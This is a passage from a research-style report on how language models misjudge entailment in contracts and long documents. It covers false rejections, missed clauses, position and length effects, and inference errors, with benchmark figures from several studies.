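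There is little evidence on how newer models would do. The *PRELUDE* project page gives no results for later models, and *Benchmarking Narrative Comprehension in Long-Context Large Language Models*, a conference poster by PRELUDE researcher Li, still names Gemini 2.5 Pro as the best performer. Much stronger models have since appeared, so these 2025 scores are not a guide to current systems.

The findings also need some adapting before they apply to contracts. The novel doesn't establish that Faria studied in Bologna, so a model that declined to say it does would be right under any standard of entailment. The error in PRELUDE is to claim that the novel rules this out. The equivalent error with a contract is to tell a client that it forbids something it merely doesn't mention.

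### A stricter threshold or a weaker ability

A high rate of false rejections can mean that a model requires too much support, or that it can't distinguish supported claims from unsupported ones. These are different faults. Suppose that a model reads 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims and rates the support for each as strong, moderate or weak:

| Model's rating | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
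|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60 | 5 |
| Moderate | 30 | 15 |
| Weak | 10 | 80 |

If the model accepts claims it rates as having strong or moderate support, it makes 10 false rejections and 20 false acceptances. Raising the threshold to strong support, with the same ratings, increases false rejections to 40 and reduces false acceptances to 5.

A less able model might rate 60 of the supported claims and 40 of the unsupported ones as strong or moderate, and accept all of these. Like the first model, it would make 40 false rejections, but it would also make 40 false acceptances. A user could correct the first model by lowering its threshold, but doing the same with the second would let through still more unsupported claims. The user therefore has to count false acceptances as well as false rejections to tell the two models apart.

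The retrieved passages in PRELUDE mainly raised DeepSeek-R1's threshold for accepting a claim. Its total errors hardly changed, from about 295 without the passages to 313 with them, but false rejections rose from about 103 to 269 while false acceptances fell from about 192 to 44. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already strict without any text, which may be why the passages changed its answers less.

Prompts can have the same effect. Jin and Chen first asked for only a yes or no, then for an explanation too, and finally for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. The table shows the share of correct programs that two of the models rejected on two of the three collections, HumanEval and MBPP.

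| Model and collection | Yes or no only | With explanation | With explanation and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o, MBPP | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MBPP | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |

On MBPP, the longest prompt raised GPT-4o's false rejections from 184 to 451 and cut its false acceptances from 19 to almost none. The prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation can't have led the model to reject the program. The request to explain and repair a fault seems to have made the model more likely to report one. Similarly, asking a model to explain any problems it finds may make it more likely to reject a claim that a contract supports.

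In Verma's citation test, extended reasoning improved GPT-5.4's ability to tell valid citations from invalid ones, as well as changing its threshold for rejecting them. Some of the citations pointed to the wrong page of the right case. Without extended reasoning, the model caught 48.5% of these in court opinions and rejected 15.6% of the valid citations. With it, the model caught 59.8% and rejected 13.1%. A change of threshold alone could not have improved both rates.

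The stricter prompt, by contrast, increased both kinds of rejection:

| Model | Wrong pages caught, standard prompt | Wrong pages caught, strict prompt | Valid citations rejected, standard prompt | Valid citations rejected, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 73.2% | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 67.7% | 11.0% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 51.5% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
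| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 77.9% | 11.9% | 36.4% |

Verma concludes that the prompt makes models "more skeptical overall, not more selective". That describes Gemini 2.5 Flash well, since its rejection rate rose more for valid citations than for wrong pages. It fits Claude Opus 4.6 less well. That model caught 15 percentage points more of the wrong pages while rejecting only one point more of the valid citations, so the prompt seems to have improved its checking.

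Some of the "valid" citations that the models rejected may not have supported the point, in which case rejecting them was not nit-picking. Verma assumed that the original citations in the opinions and briefs were correct. When three legal analysts reviewed a small sample of original and altered citations, they agreed with the assigned labels 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs.

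## Overlooked cues: missing evidence that is in the document

A model overlooks a cue when it answers without taking the deciding passage into account. Its answer may be a sensible reading of the rest of the document, but it is not just a stricter or looser reading, because both standards of entailment apply to the whole document. Nit-picking is a different error, in which the model takes the passage into account but holds it to too strict a standard.

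A cue can go missing in three places, and each calls for a different test:

| Where the cue is lost | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model | Retrieval leaves the passage out, or software cuts off the end of a long document. | Search the model's input for the passage. If it isn't there, add it and ask again. |
| In the reading | The passage is in the input, but the model answers as if it weren't. | Remove everything except the deciding passages and ask again. |
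| Between clauses | The model takes in each passage but misses that one changes the effect of another. | State the connection in the prompt and ask again. |

It makes sense to run the tests in this order and stop when the answer becomes correct. If the answer is still wrong after the prompt spells out the connection, the error is probably an erroneous inference or nit-picking rather than an overlooked cue.

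A model's answers vary from run to run, so one corrected answer may be luck. Cutting a document down to the deciding passages also brings them closer together, which could help the model connect them. To control for this, researchers can keep the document at full length and only move the passages next to each other.

To tell whether a system missed evidence, someone has to know which passages decide the question. Human experts marked the evidence pages for every question in *XL-DocBench*, so the researchers could compare how often a system found the right pages with how often it answered correctly. This comparison distinguishes systems that seldom find the evidence from those that find it but still answer wrongly, which a score for correct answers alone can't do.

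### A contract in which three clauses reverse the answer

An invented agreement between a testing laboratory and its client contains these four clauses, several pages apart:

> 1. "Client Data" means information that the Client supplies and all results of tests on the Client's samples.
>
> 4. The Laboratory may publish the results of its work at any time, including after this Agreement ends.
>
> 9. While this Agreement is in force, clause 4 does not apply to Client Data, which the Laboratory shall keep secret.
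>
> 17. Clause 9 continues to apply for five years after termination, as if this Agreement were still in force.

The claim is that a year after the Agreement ends, the Laboratory may publish the results of its tests on the Client's samples.

Clause 4 seems to settle the matter. It covers publication, results and the period after the Agreement ends, so the obvious label is entailment.

Clause 9 makes an exception for Client Data. Clause 1 extends that term to the Laboratory's own test results, although in everyday language "client data" suggests information that the client handed over. Clause 17, a survival clause, keeps the exception in force for five years after the rest of the contract has ended. The Laboratory must therefore still keep the results secret a year after the end, so the correct label for the claim is contradiction.

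| Clause the model misses | What it concludes from the others | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|
| 9, the exception | Clause 4 allows publication without limit. | Entailment |
| 1, the definition | The Laboratory's own results are not Client Data, so clause 4 applies. | Entailment |
| 17, the survival clause | The exception ended with the Agreement, so clause 4 applies again. | Entailment |
| None | The Laboratory must keep the results secret. | Contradiction |

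Each omission leads to the same wrong label, so you can't tell from the label which clause the model missed. A more cautious model that missed clause 1 might notice that "Client Data" is capitalized and answer "not mentioned". That answer would also be wrong, but less likely to lead the Laboratory to breach the contract.

The oversight can cause a false acceptance or a false rejection, depending on how the claim is worded. For example, the contract entails that the Laboratory must keep these results secret for a year after the Agreement ends, but a model that missed any of the three clauses would reject that claim. If the claim concerned publication six years after the Agreement ends, a model that had read only clause 4 would be right by accident, because the survival period would be over and clause 4 would apply.

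Retrieval is likely to find clause 4, which shares several words with the claim. It is less likely to find clause 17, which shares very few and matters only because it refers to clause 9. The ContractNLI prompt in *HARDEN* tells models to distinguish "exceptions, definitions, survival clauses, and explicit negation", which covers all the clauses that matter here. An instruction like this may help a model that has the full contract, but it can't supply a clause that retrieval missed.

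### Cues that never reach the model

In the audit, GPT-4o was nearly four times as likely to reject a supported claim when retrieval had missed the moderators' passage. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) examined the same problem for definitions in commercial contracts. In its retrieval experiments, the software selected eight passages for each question, and only 29% to 44% of these selections included the relevant definition.

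One of their contracts requires a distributor to report unauthorised use of the "Trademarks", which the contract defines as the names listed in an exhibit. Nothing in the reporting clause itself shows that the term covers only those names. Asked whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list, GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, answered incorrectly without the definition and correctly with it.

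To study this under controlled conditions, Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, then asked multiple-choice questions without supplying the definitions. The error rates depended on the kind of word:

| Kind of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44% | 37% |
| Invented word | 25% | 13% |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 15% | 4% |

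Both models made more errors on familiar words with new meanings than on words they had never seen. A likely reason is that a familiar word already has a plausible meaning, so nothing prompts the model to look for another.

The models' confidence was a poor indicator of their errors. DeepSeek V4 Flash initially answered 229 of 761 questions incorrectly. When the researchers asked each of those questions ten more times, the model repeated the same wrong answer every time in 93 cases. For common words with new meanings, its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones, so asking a model whether it is sure is a poor way to discover that a definition is missing.

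Models wrote these questions and the answer key, so the questions are not a sample of what people ask about contracts. When two other models checked 20 of the contract questions, both supported the key for only 13. Wu and Xiao also added relevant definitions to the ContractNLI task, and accuracy rose by only 1.1 percentage points. The 17 claims in that dataset don't seem to depend on unusual definitions very often. A missing definition matters most for a question about something near the edge of a defined term, such as a name that resembles a listed trademark.

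### Evidence in the middle of a long text

Giving a model the whole document avoids retrieval errors, but it may still not use all of the text. Earlier research found that models used information near the beginning or end of a long input better than information in the middle, an effect known as "lost in the middle".

*Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), a study for the 2026 SIGIR conference on information retrieval, tested whether the effect also appears when models check claims. It used three datasets of claims with evidence, mostly from Wikipedia: HOVER, FEVEROUS and ClimateFEVER. Five open models, Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Qwen3 (8 and 32 billion), had to decide whether the evidence supported or refuted each claim.

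The researchers put all the evidence for a claim in one block and surrounded it with filler. They made inputs of about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, and placed the block at eleven evenly spaced positions from start to end, which gave 44 combinations for each model. They also tested the models with the claim alone, and with the claim and evidence but no filler.

Accuracy was generally highest when the evidence was at the start or end, and average accuracy was usually lower at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens than at 2,000. The table gives results for three of the models on FEVEROUS. Each range spans a model's lowest to highest scores across the four input lengths.

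| Model | Claim only | Evidence, no filler | Evidence at start | Evidence in middle | Evidence at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62% | 82% | 69–75% | 52–63% | 67–76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62% | 82% | 83–84% | 71–83% | 79–82% |
| Qwen3 32B | 64% | 82% | 80–84% | 76–83% | 70–81% |

Qwen2.5 7B scored 52% when the evidence was in the middle of 16,000 tokens. Guessing would give about the same score on this balanced set of claims. The model did better with no evidence, so the filler seems to have disrupted its use of its own knowledge as well as hiding the evidence.

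The larger models fit the pattern less closely. Llama 3.1 70B scored 83% with the evidence in the middle of 2,000 tokens but 71% at 8,000, so the middle position lowered its score only when the text was long. Both Qwen3 models did worst on average at 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000. Qwen3 32B was the least sensitive to length overall, and its lowest FEVEROUS score in the table came when the evidence was at the end.

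The filler came from Wikipedia's article on llamas and had nothing to do with the claims. In a contract, the irrelevant clauses look much like the relevant ones, so real documents may be harder. But thousands of words about llamas in the middle of a fact-checking task may confuse a small model in ways that a coherent document would not. The evidence was in a single block, so the study can't show how well models combine clauses from different pages.

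### Which older findings still hold

Large models now do only slightly worse when the answer is in the middle of the input, at least in English. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document among five positions. They report that in earlier work GPT-3.5 lost more than 20 percentage points when the document was in the middle. For GPT-5.2, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points in English, which could be due to chance with 500 questions at each position.

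Most of the models still did slightly better when the document came first or last. The gap was larger in some other languages, reaching about 6 points in Arabic for two large DeepSeek models. When these models reasoned at length before answering, their accuracy hardly depended on position.

Training probably explains part of the improvement. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked Hunyuan-A13B as it trained on long texts, and its weakness in the middle shrank considerably. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues mathematically that the weakness is present in the design of these models before any training, and calls it a "structural inevitability". The results for recent models suggest that training can largely overcome this initial weakness.

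The effect of length has persisted more than the effect of position. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, programming and question answering. Performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information. It fell by a similar amount when the evidence came immediately before the question, so moving a clause to a favourable position does not make up for the length of the document.

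More recent models also do worse on longer documents. In *XL-DocBench*, where the typical question comes with 211 pages, accuracy fell with length for every model that read the documents directly, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which can both take in a million tokens. Given the text of the documents, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 39.8% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 37.3%. The best system, which used GPT-5.4 and searched for relevant pages in several rounds, reached 44.0%. Two other search systems that used GPT-5.4 did worse than the model on its own.

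These scores are low partly because the benchmark's creators removed questions that were too easy. Scores on other long texts are higher. In *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test on long online discussions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 60.0%, or 66.7% when it reasoned step by step. Stronger models have appeared since both tests, and the scores are a better guide to where the difficulty lies than to how often a current model would fail.

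### FIND: planted errors in long documents

Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2026), in *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, tested whether models detect conflicts between two parts of a document without being told where to look. Their benchmark, FIND, contains 375 test documents with a median length of 35,000 tokens, and a quarter are longer than 78,000 tokens. Most are financial or economic reports. Financial experts planted one inconsistency in each document, which took two hours on average, including review.

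In one example, the text gives a town's free cash for 2023 as $32,813,163, while the table gives $38,813,163. In another, a paragraph about part-time workers cites a table on a different subject. The model had to list every inconsistency it could find, quote the passages involved and explain each conflict.

GPT-5 was the best of the eleven models, recovering 64% of the planted inconsistencies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was close behind with 61%. GPT-5's results varied widely between types of document:

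| Type of document | Average length in tokens | Planted inconsistencies found |
|---|---|---|
| US labour statistics reports | 10,000 | 87% |
| Credit reports on planned bond deals | 12,000 | 67% |
| Quarterly company filings | 63,000 | 73% |
| Non-fiction books | 109,000 | 52% |
| Municipal bond disclosures | 123,000 | 43% |

GPT-5's recall fell by about 2.6 percentage points for every additional 10,000 tokens, after allowing for the type of document and of inconsistency. The researchers did not test the same document at different lengths, so this is a correlation. GPT-5 also found 54% of structural inconsistencies, such as a reference to the wrong table, compared with 68% of numerical ones.

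The researchers cut off documents at 105,000 tokens to limit costs, but this never removed the planted evidence from GPT-5's input. The model therefore had the conflicting passages in every case it missed. It either failed to use one of them or failed to connect them, and the overall score does not show which.

#### False alarms and genuine errors

GPT-5 also reported inconsistencies that nobody had planted. Financial experts examined these in 25 documents of each type, where GPT-5 made an average of 2.6 suggestions per document. The experts judged 52.5% to be genuine inconsistencies and another 14% to be useful to someone preparing the document, though not strictly inconsistencies. The remaining third were false alarms, a little under one per document.

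The experts found these judgements difficult, agreeing on only 58.8% of the suggestions before they discussed them. Some of the apparent false alarms may therefore reflect how strictly the experts defined an inconsistency, much as whether a rejection counts as false can depend on the standard of entailment.

The model did better on research papers about language technology. Two of the researchers judged 136 of its 196 suggestions on 50 papers to be real errors that the papers' authors had missed. None of the errors changed a paper's conclusions. The researchers also used models to find five inconsistencies in a draft of their own paper.

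Known errors that occurred naturally were harder to find than planted ones. For 25 of the research papers, the authors had corrected at least one inconsistency in a later version, and GPT-5 found the known error in 12 of those papers. In another set of 45 financial reports, analysts had found inconsistencies, mostly in long tables, and the best model found only 11% of those inconsistencies. A typical error in these reports involved 19 pieces of text, compared with about five in FIND, so the model had to check long sums rather than just compare two figures. The 64% should not be taken as GPT-5's general rate of finding errors.

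FIND is a better guide to whether a model such as GPT-5 will notice a conflict that the user hasn't asked about than to how often it would find the evidence for a stated claim. A claim about publishing test results points the model to clauses on publication, whereas FIND includes no such hint.

### Connecting definitions, exceptions and cross-references

A model can receive all the relevant clauses and still treat each one separately. *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026), a study of contract inference, describes retrieving evidence as only part of the task.

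Wu and Xiao asked GPT-5.6 Terra 1,500 contract questions, chosen to include many difficult ones, with and without the relevant definition. Adding the definition raised accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%. It corrected 163 of the 320 initial errors but also turned 83 correct answers into wrong ones.

The other 157 errors have several possible explanations. Some questions were faulty, and some definitions depended on another part of the contract, such as an exhibit that the published version left out. The model may also have applied definitions incorrectly. The researchers could not say how much each contributed.

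On a separate set of 671 questions written around the definitions, the original contract wording raised accuracy from 77.2% to 98.2%. Models therefore seem able to apply a definition when the question depends on it directly. In the laboratory contract, the definition of Client Data matters only because clause 9 uses the term, and clause 9 matters a year later only because of clause 17, so a model could explain each clause correctly and still answer the question wrongly.

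Models have similar difficulty with exceptions to exceptions. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on rules in which one condition lifts a requirement and a further condition can restore it. The models were given the complete rules, so retrieval could not have caused any error. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of 68 cases correctly under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. The researchers ran the seven failed cases ten times each, and all 70 answers were wrong. In every error in the March tests, a model rejected an eligible applicant or a valid insurance claim.

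By April, the model got about 67 of the 68 cases right, although its name and version number had not changed. Simpson and colleagues work for a company that sells software for applying such rules, so they have a commercial interest in showing that language models are unreliable, but they published the improvement. The March result shows that a model can consistently miss the same connection, but it is no longer good evidence that frontier models usually do.

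*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) lists cross-references and specially defined terms among the main obstacles for software that searches legal codes. In its evaluation, STARA, a search system that takes the structure of statutes into account, reached 83% accuracy on the LaborBench test, 14% better than the best model in the original evaluation. Better search helped a good deal, but all the systems evaluated in the paper still misinterpreted some statutory exceptions.

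*XL-DocBench* has a separate category for questions in which one passage refers the reader to another. The best system answered 41.0% of these correctly, slightly below its overall score of 44.0%. It scored 49.2% on questions about compliance, which include special cases and exceptions. Questions that required checking whether a set of items was complete were harder, and no system scored above 31% on them. That task somewhat resembles establishing that a contract does not mention a point.

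Longer reasoning appears to help models connect passages as well as find them. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with extended reasoning than without it. Without it, the model failed to compare or reconcile conflicting documents in 38% of these cases, and in another 28% it cited documents but not the most relevant one. The researchers found no clear explanation for the rest. One proposed remedy is to check passages individually and then together, which makes comparing them an explicit step.

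## Erroneous inference: accepting a claim that does not follow

In an erroneous inference, a model reads the relevant text and draws a conclusion that the text does not justify. This usually leads to a false acceptance, but the model can also report a contradiction when the document leaves the matter open.

### Five forms of the error

The examples below come from an invented contract between a software supplier and a customer.

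| Form | Text | Claim the model wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying an unstated assumption | The Supplier shall repair defects that the Customer reports. | The Supplier must repair defects free of charge. |
| Reversing a one-way relation | If the Customer fails to pay, the Supplier may suspend the service. | If the Supplier suspends the service, the Customer has failed to pay. |
| Ignoring an embedding verb or a negation | The Supplier does not warrant that the software is free of defects. | The software is free of defects. |
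| Turning a reported statement into a fact | The Customer has stated that the data were lost on 3 May. | The data were lost on 3 May. |
| Answering from memory | The Supplier shall keep the Customer's data secure. | The Supplier must tell the Customer about any data breach. |

The standard of entailment matters most for the first form. A reader used to consumer guarantees might assume that repair is free, while a lawyer would look for a clause on cost. The other four forms are normally errors under both standards. For example, an ordinary reader also knows that a customer's statement can be wrong. An exception is the reversal of "only employees may see the information" into "employees may see it", which is acceptable under the ordinary standard.

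A wrong label is not enough to identify which form of the error occurred. A model might infer that the Supplier must report breaches because it treats reporting as part of security, or because its training data included many contracts with such a clause. One way to check whether the model relied on memory is to test it on the claim without the document.

### Memorised claims and common words

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) used that check on Meta's LLaMA-65B, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-540B. Their main dataset pairs short texts with short claims, each stating one relation between the same two names. They first asked each model whether the claim alone was true, false or unknown. They then replaced the relation in the text with a random one, so that the text should no longer support the claim. For example,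 they changed "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" to "George Bush resided in Texas" and kept the claim that Bush is a politician from Texas.

The models were about twice as likely to accept the unsupported claim if they already considered it true (1.9 times for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM). About a tenth of the altered texts still supported the claim, so some of these acceptances were correct. Instructing the models to ignore what they knew changed little.

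Memory also helped the models accept claims that did follow. When the researchers replaced the names in the original pairs with other well-known names of the same type, GPT-3.5's recall fell from 92.3% to 55.3%, although the logic of each pair had not changed. A model that relies on memory like this will accept too many familiar claims and reject too many unfamiliar ones.

The second habit is accepting a claim when its wording is more common than the text's. This works fairly well because general words tend to be more common than specific ones, and a specific statement often entails a general one, as "sprint" entails "run". With random texts and placeholders instead of names, the three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept a claim whose wording was more common than the text's as one whose wording was less common.

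These shortcuts inflate scores on tests where they happen to give the right label. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on pairs where its memory of the claim agreed with the label and 10.8 where it disagreed. McKenna and colleagues warn that a model answering from a legal document or a company rulebook might draw on other texts it has read. With contracts, the more likely risk is that the model relies on its memory of standard terms.

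### "Allegedly", "I hope" and "a long dress"

*Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2023) tested inferences that people find trivial. In each kind of pair below, the text does not settle the claim, so "entailment" is always wrong. The figures show how often people and three models answered "entailment".

| Text and claim | People | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
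|---|---|---|---|---|
| People were "allegedly" living in a house; they were living there. | 0% | 80% | 61% | 90% |
| Susan made a dress; Susan made a long dress. | 5% | 37% | 33% | 46% |
| "I hope" a princess has given birth; someone has given birth. | 0% | 57% | 97% | 30% |

The first row covers nine adverbs, including "probably" and "presumably". The human annotators chose "neutral" for every sampled pair, although defining entailment as "most likely true" might suggest that "Mike probably worked all night" entails "Mike worked all night". Ordinary readers seem to distinguish a text that gives them good grounds for a conclusion from one that merely describes it as probable.

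Basmov and colleagues also compared two versions of GPT-4. The later version, shown in the table, was more accurate on an easy set of true entailments (100% against 84%) but much less accurate on unsupported claims. Accuracy fell from 88% to 56% for added details and from 70% to 38% for the adverbs. This looks more like a lower threshold for accepting a claim than a general loss of ability. When a verb such as "hope" or "realise" introduced the statement, asking ChatGPT to reason step by step made it accept fewer claims, whether or not they followed.

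### Retests on newer models

Later studies have found similar biases in newer models, although most tested small or openly available ones. In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) again tested the effect of word frequency, using two Llama 3 models, Mistral-7B and a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. All four scored 8 to 14 points lower on pairs that went against the frequency pattern. Further training on an inference dataset widened the gap to between 16 and 25 points, probably because the training data contained the same pattern.

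Models also tend to accept believable conclusions, even when they don't follow. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on short logical arguments, and most did better when the logic agreed with intuition. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) lists several earlier studies with similar results. A contract reviewer should therefore be most careful with a claim that sounds like a standard term.

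A model's knowledge of the facts can interfere with its answer even when the question is only about what someone said. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026), the user states "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes whether or not X is true. The researchers tested ten open models, including Qwen 3.5, with 18 expressions in place of "believe". Depending on the expression, average accuracy on true statements was anywhere from 50 points higher to 14 points lower than on false ones.

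The most recent evidence on reported statements comes from *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026), which tested models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Jhang described everyday scenes and asked the models how likely a statement about each scene was. Jhang then added a sentence that made the statement more or less likely, presenting it either as something the model had learned or with the words "Someone said that". When presented as plain information, the added sentence moved the models' estimates by 16 to 29 points on average in the expected direction. Adding "Someone said that" reduced this shift by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of 15 set-ups and had no clear effect in the other two.

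The models therefore give a report less weight than a fact, but they still give an anonymous report much of the weight of a fact. Nobody has established how large the reduction should be in these scenes, so the results do not show that it is too small. Jhang also measured probabilities rather than entailment labels, and a model could lower its estimate slightly and still accept the claim.

A model can score well on an inference test without reading the text properly. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns from well-known tests and gave what was left to eight models. On MNLI, an older benchmark, models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% of their advantage over guessing. On ANLI, whose creators had tried to remove giveaways, they kept only 14% to 29%. Memorisation does not seem to explain these results, since the researchers found no link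 with earlier exposure to the test items, and the same difference appeared on 368 items they had just written. A better explanation is that the wording of a claim often gives away its label, for instance when a "not" signals a contradiction. Users cannot count on such clues in a real contract.

### Hearsay rewritten as fact

Software often processes a long document or conversation in stages, with one step writing notes and a later step reading only the notes. If the notes omit "the Customer has stated that", they no longer show that the loss of data was only reported. The later step may then reason correctly from a claim that the original text did not support.

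*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) reports this error in two products, mem0 and LangMem, that turn conversations into stored facts for an AI assistant. In all four test conversations, someone mentions that a colleague, Alice, has become an administrator. Alice later loses that status, but the software never receives the update. Both products stored the remark as a plain, confident statement every time. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the stored note to decide on Alice's requests for access, it wrongly granted 69% of them with one product and 75% with the other. When the conversation included the correction, it wrongly granted none.

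Kwon also gave five models the claim directly in different wordings. Adding "a user states" made almost no difference for four of them, but Claude Haiku 4.5 granted fewer requests. Adding "probably" had a much larger effect, stopping the wrongful grants by both Claude models and reducing them in the other three. But most models treated "reportedly" like a flat assertion. The models seem to respond more to how confident a sentence sounds than to who is speaking. These small, artificial scenarios demonstrate the mechanism but not how often it occurs in practice.

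A second study, *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026), suggests that how often this error occurs depends heavily on the source. Kwon sorted misleading notes by what had gone wrong. Of 20 from conversations written to contain hearsay, 11 had lost a hedge, a source, a negation or a limit on the claim. Only 2 of 29 from business email had lost one of these, and the other 27 contained wrong, invented or inferred claims. For example, an email asked Lynn and Steve whether the logistics department could build a report, and the note stated that Lynn works with Steve in logistics. Kwon labelled the notes alone and gave the same label on a second reading only 70% of the time, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

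Asking another model to check the notes may catch only some of the misleading ones. On a set with 20 misleading notes, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 6 and Claude Sonnet 5 caught 10. The models explained that they approved notes because the "core fact" had survived. A contract is more like business email than gossip, but it still contains qualified statements, such as assurances given "to the best of the Supplier's knowledge", and a summary can easily drop the qualification.

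### ContractNLI under the strict standard

The most direct evidence on contracts comes from *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026), which relabelled 400 ContractNLI items under the strict standard. The paper applied the standard to contradictions too, so a claim counted as contradicted only if it and the text could not both be true.

| Change of label | Items |
|---|---|
| Entailment to neutral | 71 |
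| Contradiction to neutral | 18 |
| Neutral to entailment | 14 |
| Neutral to contradiction | 4 |
| Entailment to contradiction, or the reverse | 2 |

More than a quarter of the labels changed, mostly because the text supported the claim only with an added assumption. The two annotators agreed 81% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.627, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements were about whether an item was entailed or neutral, even though the annotators had training in formal reasoning. A logician decided these cases.

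One relabelled text allows the recipient to use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The claim is that the recipient must not use it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement. Wang and colleagues labelled this claim "neutral" because the text does not establish that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

Another clause might state it, though. Wang and colleagues do not say how much of each contract the models received, but each of their examples is about a clause long, and they list reasoning over whole documents as future work, so the models probably saw short passages. If so, some of the 71 changes may result from cutting up the contracts, and the full text could strictly entail the claim.

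At least one label is also open to question. The researchers gave the label "neutral" to the claim that confidential information may include information conveyed verbally. But the text covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed", and speech is one way of disclosing information, so a strict reader could reasonably accept the claim.

For some of the items that had become neutral, the researchers wrote a slightly different claim that the text did settle. This brought the dataset to 610 items. They then gave five models the annotation guidelines as a prompt, with instructions to rely only on the text and not on common business practice. Error rates are percentages of all items:

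| Model | Neutral labelled entailment | Entailment labelled neutral | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3% | 2.5% | 63.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1% | 9.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4% | 6.5% | 66.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9% | 1.3% | 65.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4% | 4.2% | 55.9% |

All five models labelled neutral claims as entailed more often than they labelled entailed claims as neutral, although the prompt warned them against adding assumptions. Claude also mislabelled neutral claims as contradictions in 10.5% of all items, so it inferred both support and contradiction that the text did not provide. Claude was a strong model in early 2026, but newer models have overtaken it, so these error rates may no longer apply to the best systems.

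### Logical formulas and the Z3 solver

Translating a contract into logic can expose unstated assumptions. Wang and colleagues had each model find the relevant clauses, use the same symbol for expressions with the same meaning, write the text and the claim as logical formulas, and state any assumptions explicitly. Z3, a solver program, then checked whether the formulas could all be true together.

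"Only employees may see the information" and "employees may see the information" would become:

Text: for every person x, MaySee(x) → Employee(x)

Claim: for every person x, Employee(x) → MaySee(x)

The solver first searches for a situation in which the text is true and the claim is false. It finds one, such as an employee who is not allowed to see the information, so the text does not entail the claim. It then searches for a situation in which both are true and finds one, so the label is neutral. The claim follows only if someone adds the rule that an exception to a ban grants permission. A lawyer can then see that assumption and decide whether to accept it.

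The researchers compared plain labelling with two methods that used the formulas, one in which the model read them and then gave a label, and one in which Z3 gave the label.

| Model | Plain labelling | Model reasons over formulas | Z3 solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
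| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Always answering "neutral" would have scored 48%, so the solver was of little use with three of the models. Faulty code caused much of the problem. After three rounds of repair, 28.7% of Llama's programs and 23.6% of DeepSeek's still gave no valid result, while all of Claude's did. A fourth version of the test used the same detailed prompt as the formula methods but asked directly for a label. Every model did worse on it than with plain labelling, so the longer instructions alone do not explain Claude's improvement.

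Claude's result with the solver is uncertain. The published error types for that method add up to 12% of items, which would mean 88% accuracy rather than 74.5%. If the 12% figure is right, the solver did better than Claude's own reasoning over the formulas, which reverses the ranking of the two methods.

#### Results that the solver did not give

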